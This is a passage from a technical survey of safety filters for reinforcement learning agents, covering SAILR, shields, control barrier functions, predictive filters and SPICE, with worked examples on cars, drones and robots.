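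The subtraction makes the biggest difference in states where the backup policy can no longer prevent a crash. When the car is 8 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, with full braking as the backup policy and $\gamma = 0.95$, braking at once leads to a crash on the twelfth step and scores 0.54. Coasting for one step before braking leads to a crash on the eleventh and scores 0.57. A filter that compares the raw score with a threshold of 0.3, as Recovery RL does, rejects both actions. SAILR, with a threshold of 0.08, allows the coasting because its score is only 0.03 higher than the backup policy's.

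Wagener and colleagues count this as a strength. In their view, the agent should be free to explore when the backup policy wouldn't prevent a failure, and filters based on raw scores are too conservative in such states. This makes sense for a walking robot with a poor backup policy, because the agent's own actions may offer a better way out. It makes less sense for the car, which hits the wall at about 5.5 m/s after coasting and 4.5 m/s after braking immediately, because the score counts both crashes as the same failure.

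Subtracting also removes any error that is the same for every action in a state. One such error is underestimating the danger of all the actions equally, which can make a fixed threshold on the raw score miss unsafe actions.

Under an advantage rule, small increases in danger can add up. With $\eta = 0.08$, each step can raise the backup policy's failure probability by up to 0.08 without triggering an intervention, so twelve steps can raise it from 0 to 0.96. A threshold on the raw score would stop the agent much earlier. The problem does not arise when the score is exact and $\eta = 0$.

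### Ending the episode with a penalty

When SAILR intervenes, the backup policy controls the real system, but the learning algorithm receives a record in which the proposed action ended the episode and incurred a penalty. Recovery RL also records the proposed action, but it lets the episode continue from the state the recovery policy reaches.

The policy therefore trains on a substitute problem with no safety constraint, so any standard algorithm can solve it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020) describes an earlier method in which a "teacher" program intervenes to keep a learning agent safe and improves its choice of interventions from one learner to the next. Wagener and colleagues object that this method still needs a solver for constrained problems and doesn't specify how to construct the interventions.

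Because a policy trained this way learns to avoid interventions, it can run without the filter after training. This helps if the filter depends on a planner that is too slow for everyday use. The agent gives up some reward, however, because it never learns what would have happened after a blocked action. If the best policy has a 1% chance of triggering an intervention and $\gamma = 0.99$, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 2 from a maximum possible return of 100.

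The substitute problem works only if every state has at least one permitted action. Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 1 by entering a state where the filter blocks every action, and any other choice earns 0. A penalty of 1 on the next step lowers the return by only 0.99 after discounting, so the agent still enters the state. To deter the agent, the penalty has to be above 2.7 if it comes 100 steps later and above 150 if it comes 500 steps later, and penalties that large make learning unstable.

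SAILR's rule always allows at least one action if $\eta$ is at least 0, because the lowest-scoring action can't score higher than the backup policy's choice. A fixed threshold on the raw score blocks every action in a state where failure is already unavoidable.

Wendl, As and colleagues (*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, 2026) also end episodes at an intervention, but only in episodes simulated by a learned model. They replace the fixed penalty with a cautious estimate of the reward the backup policy would have earned from then on, so the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty. They also object that SAILR's performance guarantee depends on interventions becoming rare, and that nobody has given conditions under which they do. Their method kept to its cost limit on all five simulated tasks with altered dynamics. On each task, its reward roughly matched or exceeded that of every competitor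 that also kept to the limit. The competitors included SAILR.

### How a small error adds up

Wagener and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for scores that meet a condition called admissibility. The scores must lie between 0 and $\gamma$ in safe states and satisfy

$$\bar Q(s,a) + \sigma \ge c(s,a) + \gamma\,E\left[\bar Q(s',\mu)\right],$$

where $c$ is 1 when the agent enters the unsafe set and 0 otherwise. An action's score may thus be at most $\sigma$ lower than the next state's score implies. The exact score of the backup policy needs no such slack, so its $\sigma$ is 0.

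Whatever actions the agent proposes, its discounted failure probability under the filter is then at most

$$\bar Q(s_0,\mu) + \frac{\sigma + \eta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state. Without the filter, the bound rises by the amount by which the trained policy falls short of the best return in the substitute problem, if the penalty is 1.

Suppose a critic's score is never wrong by more than $\Delta$. At worst, it underestimates the proposed action's danger by $\Delta$ and overestimates the backup policy's by $\Delta$, so the filter misses a difference of $2\Delta$. The exact slack is $(1+\gamma)\Delta$. With $\Delta = 0.001$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and a threshold of zero, the errors add

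$$\frac{1.99 \times 0.001}{0.01} = 0.199$$

to the bound. An error of a tenth of a percentage point can therefore add almost 20 percentage points to the permitted failure probability. A tighter inequality inside the proof gives 0.166 if the backup policy's own score at the start is 0.

This is a worst case, which occurs only if the critic errs in the harmful direction by the full amount in every state the agent visits. Errors that average out over the agent's actions add nothing, but they probably won't average out completely because the filter favours actions whose danger the critic underestimates.

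Making the critic pessimistic helps this rule less than it helps a threshold on the raw score. A critic that returns 0.99 for every action in every safe state is admissible with $\sigma = 0$, but all its advantages are zero, so SAILR never intervenes. The theorem still holds because the first term of the bound is then 0.99, which is too high a failure probability to offer any protection.

Under the same theory, planning $k$ steps ahead with an exact model before using the approximate score multiplies the slack by $\gamma^k$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, planning 16 steps ahead reduces the slack by only 15%, and halving it takes 69 steps.

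### The point robot

The experiment comparing a network with a model uses a simulated point robot that earns reward for following a circle of radius 5 at high speed. The robot has to stay within 2.5 units of the centre line, so it can't follow the whole circle. Its top speed is 2 units per second, it can brake at 1 unit per second squared along each axis, and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. The backup policy brakes until the robot stops.

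To generate training data, Wagener and colleagues built a grid of 10 million points over the four state variables and two action variables, with about 15 values per variable. From each point they simulated one action followed by the backup policy and added up the discounted cost. They built a similar dataset for the backup policy's own score and trained two networks on each dataset. As a precaution, the filter uses the higher of the two predictions for the proposed action and the lower of the two for the backup policy.

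This caution makes the predicted advantages too high on average. At a threshold of zero, the filter might block even the backup policy's own action in some states, which may be why the network needed a threshold of 0.08. At that threshold the theorem guarantees nothing, because the threshold alone adds 8 to the bound. Even with a perfect critic, the tighter inequality permits a failure probability of 0.89.

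The two model versions calculated the score by simulating the backup policy each time. One model used the robot's true mass and the other used half of it. Both versions had a threshold of zero.

All three versions of SAILR had fewer violations in training than a primal-dual method, a version of Conservative Safety Critics, and CPO. After training, with the filter off, they were also safer and earned more reward. Each method was run ten times.

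Training the network took more data than training the policy. The policy learned from 500 rounds of 4,000 steps, or 2 million environment interactions. The network needed 10 million starting points, each followed by a braking run of up to 20 steps, not counting the second dataset. Many of these runs started at high speed right next to the boundary, where a real robot would have crossed it, and all of them took place before the violation count began. The network therefore had a large advantage over Conservative Safety Critics, which has to learn its critic during policy training.

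### What happens with the raw failure signal

In the main experiment, SAILR computed its scores from a smoothed cost instead of the raw failure signal. The smoothed cost is 0 until the robot is within half a unit of the boundary, then rises steadily to 1 at the boundary. Wagener and colleagues also ran the point robot with the raw signal. In that run, only the version with the accurate model trained safely and reached a high return. With the half-mass model, violations mounted during training, and the trained policy was less safe and earned a lower return.

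The network's errors probably arise because the raw signal makes the true score jump. A lack of data doesn't explain them, since the training points covered the whole space. A robot heading for the boundary at 2 units per second needs 2 units to stop. If it brakes slightly too late, it crosses the boundary after about 20 steps and the score is $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$, but if it brakes slightly earlier, the score is 0. A network's output changes continuously, so its error must be at least 0.41 somewhere near the jump. More data can narrow the region with large errors but can't reduce the largest error below 0.41. A program that simulates the braking with an accurate model reproduces the jump exactly.

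The model with half the mass predicts that the robot brakes twice as hard as it really does and needs only 1 unit to stop from top speed. The filter therefore intervenes about 1 unit from the boundary, and the robot crosses it at about 1.4 units per second.

With the smoothed cost, the biased model produced far fewer violations, and learning became more stable. Smoothing removes the jump, but it also adds a safety margin, because the filter acts to stop the robot half a unit before the boundary. For a robot heading straight for the boundary, that margin fully makes up for the wrong mass at speeds up to about 1.4. At top speed the robot still crosses the boundary, but at 1 unit per second.

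The theorem requires scores of at most 0.99, however, and the smoothed cost can produce higher ones. A robot that has stopped 0.1 units from the boundary has a cost of 0.8 on every step, which adds up to a discounted total of 80 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The theorem doesn't cover such scores unless a program caps them.

In the dispute about neural predictors, this experiment is good evidence that a network can have harmful approximation errors even with complete data, and equally good evidence that a wrong model causes violations. It can't settle whether an accurate network or an accurate model takes fewer environment interactions to learn, because the researchers supplied the models and the robot never had to learn one. The biased model also had a single number wrong, in every state and throughout training, whereas a learned model's errors differ from state to state and usually shrink as data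 come in.

### A planner and a one-step check

The other task uses the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for speed. One of its links must stay between heights of 0.4 and 1. Wagener and colleagues didn't test a network on this task. A grid like the point robot's would be impossible, because the half-cheetah has 17 state measurements and 6 joint controls, and 15 values for each would give about $10^{27}$ points.

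One version of the filter uses a planner as its backup policy. The planner searches for a sequence of actions that keeps the link between 0.45 and 0.95 over the next 16 steps, and the filter calculates the score from the predicted result. The planner's model has either the true mass of 14 or a mass of 12. Another version uses an accurate model to check only the next step, and intervenes if the predicted height is outside 0.4 to 0.9.

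All three had orders of magnitude fewer training violations than the competing methods, and their final reward was comparable to CPO's. A 14% error in the mass therefore did little harm here. But the planner needed a lot of computation, and each run took 24 hours on a 64-core server.

The one-step check had no violations during training, but the simulator ended the episode each time the check intervened, so no controller had to catch a robot that was already falling. A real robot can't stop in mid-fall, so this result doesn't refute the argument that looking one step ahead is close to useless. After training, with the filter switched off, the policy trained with this check was consistently unsafe, while the policies trained with the planner were consistently safe.

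Wagener and colleagues suspect that the one-step check sometimes detects a fall too late, when every action may lead to one and none is permitted. The agent can then gain more reward by running fast and accepting the penalty. Their tests with different penalties fit this explanation. With the planner, the agent learned to be safe under any penalty above zero, but the one-step check required a fairly large one. With either filter, larger penalties made the final policy safer but reduced its reward.

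### One fallback policy with two checks

Oh and colleagues later made a similar comparison on two simulated-car tasks, using a learned backup policy. One filter gets the reachability value of the current state from a neural network and switches to the backup policy if the value is too low. The other runs the simulator forward with the proposed action and then the backup policy, and accepts the action if the car almost comes to a stop within 100 steps without a violation.

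The simulation check had no violations during training in any of the five runs per task. The network check had some, even though Oh and colleagues tuned its threshold separately for each task. They attribute these violations to approximation error. The network check still had fewer violations than CPO or an agent without a filter. On the task of driving fast around a circle inside a square wall, the simulation check also led to a much higher return.

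Both filters use the same backup policy, so the violations come from the network's wrong predictions and not from a weak backup policy. However, the comparison favours simulation as much as possible, because the model is the environment itself. Both filters also needed long training beforehand. The backup policy and its value network took 2 million training steps in the simulator, more than ten times the number over which Oh and colleagues counted violations on either task.

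## Safety filters computed from a given model

A designer who has a model of the system can compute a safety filter from it before the agent acts, without needing any failures first. The three common methods each keep the agent inside a controlled-invariant set, a set of safe states that some controller can keep the system in forever. The largest such set contains every safe state except the irrecoverable ones.

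### Shields on a finite model

If the model has a finite number of states, a model checker (a program that tests a property on every state of a model) can find this largest set by elimination. A toy version of the braking car has 0 to 9 cells left before the wall and a speed of 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step, which makes 40 states. At each step the car lowers its speed by 1, keeps it or raises it by 1, then moves forward by the new speed.

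The program first removes the three states in which every action causes a crash, which are speed 3 with 0 cells or 1 cell left and speed 2 with 0 cells left. Next it removes the states in which every action leads to a crash or to a state already removed. Speed 3 with 2 cells left is removed in this round, because even braking leads to speed 2 with 0 cells left. Another round removes nothing more, so 36 states remain. The shield is a table of the actions that keep the car within these 36. At speed 2 with 3 cells left, for example, it allows braking and keeping speed but not accelerating.

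A shield that allows no risk becomes much more restrictive when the model includes chance. If the brakes fail to respond in 1% of steps, for example, they could fail every time, so the shield rules out every state in which the car is moving, and the car can only stand still. For the car to drive, the designer has to accept some probability of failure and have the model checker calculate it for each action.

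Looking up an action in a table takes almost no time, but building the table can be impossible. A drone with 12 state variables, each divided into ten intervals, has a trillion states. A real car also moves continuously, so the model has to list every cell that the car could reach from anywhere inside its current cell. If the list leaves one out, the guarantee doesn't carry over to the real car.

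### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the table with a formula. The designer supplies a function $h$ that is negative outside the permitted region and zero or above inside it, and the filter limits how fast $h$ may fall:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h.$$

If $h$ is the distance to a pillar and $\alpha$ is 2 per second, a robot 2 metres away may approach at up to 4 m/s. The limit falls to 1 m/s at half a metre and to zero at the pillar.

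At each step the filter picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, treat the action as a velocity $v$, so the filter has to solve

$$\min_{v}\ \|v - v_{\text{policy}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h^\top v \ge -\alpha h.$$

With a single barrier, no solver is necessary. If the proposed velocity breaks the inequality, the answer is

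$$v_{\text{safe}} = v_{\text{policy}} + \frac{-\alpha h - \nabla h^\top v_{\text{policy}}}{\|\nabla h\|^2}\,\nabla h.$$

For a robot half a metre from a pillar straight ahead, $\nabla h = (-1, 0)$. If the policy proposes 3 m/s forwards and 1 m/s sideways, the filter cuts the forward speed to 1 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The formula resembles the one-step correction of Dalal and colleagues, but the designer supplies the gradient, and the limit tightens as the robot gets closer.

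The inequality applies at every instant, but a computer chooses an action only once per step. Yang and colleagues prove that after $k$ steps of length $\Delta t$

$$h_k \ge (1-\alpha\Delta t)^k h_0 - \frac{\mu(\Delta t)}{\alpha\Delta t},$$

where $\mu$ is the largest error from treating $h$ as a straight line during one step. The last term vanishes as the steps get shorter, but for any real step length the bound permits a small overshoot. They consider steps of 0.01 seconds or less short enough.

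Distance to the wall doesn't work as a barrier function for the braking car because the filter can only change the car's acceleration, which has no immediate effect on how fast the distance shrinks. The distance minus the stopping distance, $d - v^2/2a$, does work because full braking keeps it constant. But to write this formula, the designer must already know which states are irrecoverable. Those states are easy to derive for a car on a straight road, but finding them is most of the work in designing a filter for a walking robot.

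Barriers can also conflict. With a wall ahead and a lorry close behind, one barrier may require hard braking while the other rules it out, leaving no permitted action. In *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) assume for their theory that this never happens. In their aircraft example, they let the filter exceed the limits with a penalty so that it always finds a solution.

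Having many barriers also increases computing time, because the filter needs an optimisation solver to find which ones matter at each step. Mestres and colleagues observe that the answer rarely changes from one step to the next, so their program reuses the last answer and calls the solver only if a check shows that it no longer holds. In a simulation of three drones among 16 obstacles, with 54 barriers and 18 input limits, the program called the solver at 112 of 2,000 steps and ran on average 6.7 times as fast as a filter that calls the solver at every step.

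### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter needs no formula for the irrecoverable states, because it searches for a way out at every step. It looks for a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one and which ends in a terminal set, a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe forever. In a slightly simplified version of the problem that Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, give, the filter minimises $\|u_0 - a\|^2$ over plans $u_0, \dots, u_{H-1}$ subject to

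$$X_0 = \{s\}, \qquad X_{i+1} \supseteq \{\bar f(x,u_i) + w : x \in X_i,\ w \in W\},$$

$$X_i \subseteq X_{\text{safe}}, \qquad X_H \subseteq X_{\text{term}}.$$

Here $\bar f$ is the given model and $W$ contains every possible one-step error of the model. The set $X_i$ therefore contains every state the system could be in after $i$ steps. The system executes only $u_0$, and the filter plans again at the next step.

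The car approaches the wall at 10 m/s, and the filter uses steps of 0.1 seconds, a perfect model and "standing still before the wall" as the terminal set. The agent keeps proposing to coast. At 11.5 metres from the wall, the filter allows this because it finds a plan to coast for one step, brake fully for 20, and stop with half a metre to spare. At 10.5 metres, coasting for another step would leave 9.5 metres, but stopping would take 10. The filter instead makes the car brake at about 2.5 m/s², the closest action to coasting that still lets it stop in time by braking fully afterwards. From the next step on, full braking is the only valid plan, and the car comes to rest just before the wall.

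The filter can also keep its last valid plan as a fallback. If the solver runs out of time at 10.5 metres, the car can carry out the 20 steps of full braking left in the previous plan. For the same reason, one accepted action guarantees a valid plan at the next step, as long as the errors stay within $W$ and the plan allows for them.

In this example the filter needs a horizon of 21 steps. With 15 steps it would still be safe, because every plan must end in the terminal set, but it would never let the car go faster than 7 m/s. From higher speeds, no plan that starts with coasting reaches a standstill within 15 steps. A check that only looks for collisions in the next 15 steps, without a terminal set, lets the car drive into a state from which it cannot avoid a crash.

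| Filter | What the designer supplies | Work beforehand | Work at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-model shield | All states and possible transitions, unsafe set | Elimination over all states | Table lookup |
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion, function $h$, bound on disturbances | Finding $h$ | One formula, or a small optimisation with several barriers |
| Predictive filter | Equations of motion, bound on disturbances, unsafe set, terminal set and its controller | Finding the terminal set | Optimisation over a whole plan |

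The guarantees of all these filters apply only to the model. If the car's brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of the 5 in the model, the car in the example hits the wall at more than 4 m/s, although every plan was valid under the model. A designer can include weaker brakes in $W$, but then the car has to start braking 12.5 metres from the wall even when the brakes deliver the full 5 m/s².

### A drone that trains behind a filter

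Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The permitted region was 5% smaller than the figure, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would leave the region. Their predictive filter planned 20 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead. They also subtracted the squared size of each correction the filter made from the reward, and started episodes only in states where the filter could find a plan.

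With these measures, 0.22% of training steps violated a limit, compared with 82.8% for an agent without any safety measure and 67.0% for one with the best fixed penalty on violations. The first comparison somewhat overstates the filter's benefit, because the unprotected agent was rewarded for leaving the permitted region and not penalized for it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to their softening of the limits, which ensured that the solver always found a solution. In tests after training, the agent violated no limits with the filter on. They also tried CPO and the correction of Dalal and colleagues on their tasks, but neither converged.

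The filtered agent reached a return of 200, out of a possible 250, in 2.5 times fewer environment interactions than the agent without safety measures. Each training step took about five times as long (11.6 milliseconds instead of 2.3), so in simulation the filtered agent needed roughly twice the computing time to reach that return. On a real drone that acts 50 times a second, each step lasts 20 milliseconds, so the filter's extra computation would fit within the step.

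In a later experiment with a real drone, the researchers compared the filter's linear model with the drone's actual motion and found errors of up to 0.127. Because there were many outliers, they set the filter's error bound at 0.052, the average error plus three standard deviations, so the guarantee didn't cover the largest errors they had measured. The agents trained in a detailed simulator with added noise and varying physics. Between 2.7% and 11.9% of their training steps violated a limit, depending on the weight of the correction penalty, compared with 47.7% without safety measures.

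### Does a filter cost reward?

Oh and colleagues prove that a safety filter need not reduce the best achievable reward, despite the common objection that filters hinder the agent both during and after learning. Their theorem applies to a perfect filter $\phi$, which allows every action that keeps the system in the largest controlled-invariant set and replaces every other action with one that does.

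From the agent's side, the filter is part of the environment: it proposes $a$ and experiences the effects of $\phi(s,a)$. Because the filter leaves safe actions unchanged, the agent can bring about the effect of any safe action by proposing it, and it can't bring about anything else. For any estimate $V$ of the future return, this gives

$$\max_{a}\left\{r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma E[V(s')]\right\} = \max_{a\ \text{safe}}\left\{r(s,a) + \gamma E[V(s')]\right\}.$$

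An agent that chooses freely behind the filter has the same optimal value as one that chooses only among safe actions without a filter. A policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible behind the filter is therefore also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return of any policy that never fails, provided the filter stays on.

The proof would also work for a somewhat stricter filter, as long as it allows the actions that an optimal safe policy would take. A filter that assumes weak brakes may block some of those actions. The agent then learns the best behaviour that the filter permits, which can be worse than the optimal safe policy.

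Under the theorem, an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges with the filter in place, if conditions such as sufficient exploration still hold. The theorem doesn't cover how fast an agent learns. Deep reinforcement learning usually has no convergence guarantee even without a filter.

The two car tasks in the experiments of Oh and colleagues come from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated tasks. Safety Gymnasium supplies no equations of motion, and the agent observes 40 numbers in one task and 72 in the other, far too many for a grid. Both filters therefore rely on a learned backup policy, so the experiments don't test a perfect filter or one that an engineer calculated from equations. The simulation check is reliable because a stopped car is known to be safe, but nothing shows that it allows every safe action.

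Within those limits, the results support the claim that a filter needn't lower an agent's return. On the goal-reaching task, agents with and without a filter ended up with about the same return. On the circle task, the simulation check raised the return, which the theorem can't explain. Removing a restriction can't lower the best achievable return, so the unfiltered agent must have stopped short of its optimum. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the agent from wasting experience on crashes into the wall, which is close to the fastest route.

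### When many actions become one

A filter can make the optimal policy hard to learn even when it doesn't change which policy is optimal. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) studied filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one, as a barrier function does. Suppose the car has to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. Coasting, light throttle and full throttle all become braking at 2.5 m/s², so they all earn the same return, an effect Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. If the best action is to brake at 4 m/s², an agent that proposes full throttle gets no signal that coasting is closer to it. Filters that switch to a backup policy lose even more information, because in a given state they replace every rejected action with the same one.

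The harm from aliasing depends on where the learning algorithm places the filter. If the filter is part of the environment, an exact reward critic would assign the same value to all proposals that the filter maps to the same action, so its slope across them would be zero. In practice a network is never that exact, and its errors can leave enough slope for the agent to keep improving.

The alternative is to make the filter part of the policy and calculate how the executed action changes with the proposed one. For a single linear limit with gradient $g$, that derivative is

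$$\frac{\partial a^*}{\partial a} = I - \frac{g g^\top}{g^\top g},$$

which is exactly zero in the direction of $g$. For the robot in front of the pillar, the policy still learns about its sideways speed but nothing about its forward speed, however good or bad the critic is.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same optimal value. For A2C, an algorithm whose critic scores states instead of actions, they even produce identical updates. For TD3, which scores actions and has a deterministic policy, the results differed. The researchers compared the two on balancing a pendulum, stabilising a drone, steering around obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They also tested three repairs:

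- With the filter in the environment, they subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action.
- With the filter in the policy, they add the same distance to the policy's training loss. This pulls proposals to the edge of the safe set but no further.
- Also with the filter in the policy, they train an extra critic to predict the sum of future penalties. This can pull proposals into the interior of the safe set.

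The table shows average returns with TD3, where values closer to zero are better. For each repair, it shows the best result from four penalty weights, which slightly favours the repaired versions.

| Task | Filter in environment | With penalty | Filter in policy | With extra loss | With penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
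| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without repairs, a filter in the environment did clearly better than a filter in the policy on three of the four tasks. Both repairs for a filter in the policy helped on every task, but putting the filter there takes 3 to 12 times as much computing time because the program must differentiate through an optimisation problem at every update.

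The reward penalty adds little computation but is unreliable. With A2C on the pendulum, a penalty weight of 0.5 improved the average return from −177 to −25, while a weight of 2 improved it only to −156. On the obstacle task, where the best route runs along the edge of the safe set, every weight made A2C worse. With a weight of 2, the return fell from −19 to −56, and the average number of interventions, which the penalty was meant to reduce, rose from 57 to 100.

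### Switching the filter off

An agent that always trains with a filter may never learn to act safely without it. Yang and colleagues tested this on a navigation task with randomly placed obstacles, training agents with a barrier filter, a safety reward, both or neither. The safety reward penalises proposed actions that break the barrier inequality or differ from the filter's correction. The table shows how often each agent reached its goal without a collision in 1,000 test environments.

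| Training | Filter on in tests | Filter off in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Once the filter was removed, the agent trained with a filter but no safety reward did worse than the agent trained with neither. It had never experienced a collision, so it had not learned to avoid them. Adding the safety reward fixed most of this, and worked almost as well without a filter in training (91.9%) as with one (92.7%), a difference within chance. With random disturbances added to the motion, the gap grew to 87.6% against 91.7%, which is probably a real difference. During training, the agents with a filter also learned faster and avoided violations.

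Yang and colleagues then trained a humanoid robot in simulation with both the filter and the reward. They ran it without the filter because a real robot's estimate of its own state is too noisy for the filter to work. The robot walked around obstacles even when its commands steered it into them. It also climbed steps 0.3 metres high, on which a robot trained without the barrier stumbled. No safety guarantee applies to the robot, and even in training the barrier treated its body as a point that could change velocity instantly.

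Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found a similar result in drone experiments. When the penalty for corrections had a small weight, the agent's average return fell from 214 to 31 after they removed the filter. With ten times that weight, the return stayed at 211, so the agent had learned to fly the figure on its own. But every agent they tested, whatever its penalty, violated the limits without the filter.

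## Shields computed from a learned one-step model

The filters described so far need an engineer to supply the equations of motion. SPICE, the method of Anderson and colleagues, instead fits a one-step model to the agent's experience and computes a shield from that model. The designer still has to specify the unsafe set.

### The training loop

In the first epoch, the agent acts in the real environment without a shield because there is no model yet. SPICE then fits a model to the recorded transitions and trains the policy on episodes simulated by that model. In the next epoch, a shield computed from the same model protects the agent in the real environment. SPICE adds the new transitions to the dataset and refits the model, which improves both the policy and the shield.

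In the experiments, 10 real episodes alternated with 70 simulated ones, so seven out of eight training episodes could not cause any damage. Without the shield, this loop is model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), an existing method. The policy learns with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard model-free algorithm. The model is piecewise linear, meaning it uses one linear formula in each region of states and actions.

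### Carrying the safety condition backwards

The shield relies on weakest preconditions, an idea from software verification that Edsger Dijkstra described in 1976. The weakest precondition of a program is the least restrictive condition on its input that guarantees a given condition on its output. If a program adds 1 to $x$ and the output has to be positive, the weakest precondition is $x > -1$. SPICE treats the dynamics model as the program, with the current state and the action as the input and the next state as the output.

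When the policy proposes an action, the shield first replaces the model with a linear approximation around the current state and that action:

$$s' = As + Bu + c + \Delta, \qquad |\Delta_j| \le \varepsilon.$$

The vector $\Delta$ is the unknown error, and $\varepsilon$ is the bound on each of its components. The shield requires all of the next $H$ states to be safe. It substitutes the formula above for the last state, then for the one before it, and so on until only the current state and the planned actions remain. Replacing each $\Delta$ with its most harmful value within the bound then gives linear inequalities on the actions. An optimisation program finds the plan that satisfies these inequalities and whose first action is closest to the proposed one.

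Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with a car that must not exceed a speed of 1. Each step changes its speed by 0.1 times the acceleration $a$, plus noise between −0.01 and 0.01. The car is at speed 0.9 and the horizon is two steps. With the worst noise at both steps, the conditions are

$$0.9 + 0.1a_0 + 0.01 \le 1, \qquad 0.9 + 0.1a_0 + 0.1a_1 + 0.02 \le 1,$$

which simplify to $a_0 \le 0.9$ and $a_0 + a_1 \le 0.8$.

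If the policy proposes $a_0 = 1$, the closest permitted action is 0.9. It is permitted because the car can brake lightly afterwards, with $a_1 = -0.1$. The car executes only the 0.9, and the shield repeats the calculation from the speed it then measures. With the worst noise the car is now at exactly 1 and has to brake as planned, but without noise it is at 0.99 and may coast. (Anderson and colleagues print 0.8 as the corrected action, which is right only for a car that can't brake.)

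### Five steps from one-step data

Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, in *Safer Policies via Affine Representations using Koopman Dynamics*, write out the general inequality for a successor to SPICE. If a state is safe when $Ps \le q$, and the model has no constant term $c$, the condition for step $i$ is

$$PA^{i-1}Bu_0 + \dots + PBu_{i-1} \;\le\; q - PA^i s_0 - \left(|PA^{i-1}| + \dots + |P|\right)\varepsilon.$$

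Only $A$, $B$ and $\varepsilon$ come from data, and all three describe a single step, so the shield can check a five-step plan even if the agent has never carried out anything like it. A network that directly predicted whether a sequence of five actions was safe would have to learn from such sequences. With ten possible actions, there are 100,000 of them from every state.

The last term is a safety margin that grows with every step the shield predicts. In the speed example it is 0.01 for the first step and 0.02 for the second. It grows much faster in a system that amplifies small deviations, such as a pendulum falling over. If each step enlarges a deviation by 20%, the margin is about 7 times $\varepsilon$ at step 5 and 187 times $\varepsilon$ at step 20. By then there may be no plan that satisfies the inequality.

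The linear approximation also gets worse as the plan moves away from the current state. A piecewise linear model is exactly linear within one region, but a different formula applies once the plan crosses into the next. Anderson and colleagues call this the most important limitation of SPICE because it rules out long horizons.

### Unsafe sets with corners

The safe region has to be a polyhedron (a region bounded by flat surfaces) or a union of polyhedra. For the robot in the plane, a state is safe if $x \ge 2$ or $y \le 1$, so the upper left corner is unsafe. Each future state could be in either of these two pieces, so a five-step plan has $2^5 = 32$ combinations to check. With four pieces, which are enough to surround a rectangular obstacle, there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$.

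SPICE avoids this growth by requiring the robot to stay in the same piece for the whole horizon, so it solves only one optimisation problem per piece.

The shortcut of requiring all planned positions to lie in the same piece of the safe region is safe but blocks some harmless plans. For example, a robot at (1.85, 0.85) that moves right and up at a speed of 1 in each direction, with steps of 0.1 seconds, will next be at (1.95, 0.95) and then (2.05, 1.05). Both positions are safe, the first because $y \le 1$ and the second because $x \ge 2$, but no single piece contains both. With a horizon of two, the shield therefore makes the robot slow its upward motion with a deceleration of at least 5 units. To get past the corner, the robot must first enter the lower-right area, where the two pieces overlap. Anderson and colleagues argue that most practical safe regions have such overlaps or that a designer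 can add them.

### Too short a horizon for a fast car

SPICE solves much the same problem as a predictive safety filter, but its plans don't have to end in a terminal set. A plan is acceptable if the next $H$ states are safe, whatever happens afterwards. The experiments used $H = 5$.

Even with a perfect model, a five-step horizon can be too short to prevent a crash. The car approaching a wall at 10 m/s needs 10 metres to stop, but in five steps of 0.1 seconds, one of coasting and four of full braking, it travels only 4.6 metres. The shield therefore lets it coast until it is less than 4.6 metres from the wall, and the car hits the wall at more than 7 m/s. Soon after the shield first intervenes, no five-step plan satisfies the inequalities, and SPICE switches to what Anderson and colleagues describe as a simplistic backup controller. At 2.5 m/s the horizon is long enough, because the car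 can stop in five steps.

### What the theorems guarantee

The safety theorem has three conditions. The model's one-step error must stay within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta_M$, for every state and action. The linear approximation must contain the model's prediction everywhere the agent could get within $H$ steps. And the inequalities must have a solution at each of those steps, which excludes the fast car. The main text asks only for a safe starting state, while the appendix adds this last condition. If all three hold, the agent is safe after $i$ steps with probability at least

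$$(1-\delta_M)^i, \qquad i \le H.$$

With $\delta_M = 0.01$, the probability of staying safe for five steps is at least 95%. Reaching 99% over a 500-step episode requires a $\delta_M$ of about 0.00002 and a valid plan at every step. Anderson and colleagues also give a formula for the tolerable model error, but it must contain a misprint, because for 95% safety over five steps it permits a model that is wrong 98% of the time.

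Their other theorem concerns reward. It compares the average return of the shielded policies over $T$ updates with that of the best safe policy. The difference is at most of order

$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T} + \epsilon} + \beta + L_R\,\zeta + \epsilon_m + \epsilon_\pi.$$

Here $\zeta$ is the share of steps at which the shield changes the action, $L_R$ limits how quickly the return can change with the policy, $\epsilon_m$ measures how far the model differs from the environment, and $\epsilon_\pi$ is the gap between the policy that collects the data and the one in training. The sampled updates have noise $\sigma$ and bias $\beta$, and the projection adds an error $\epsilon$ to them.

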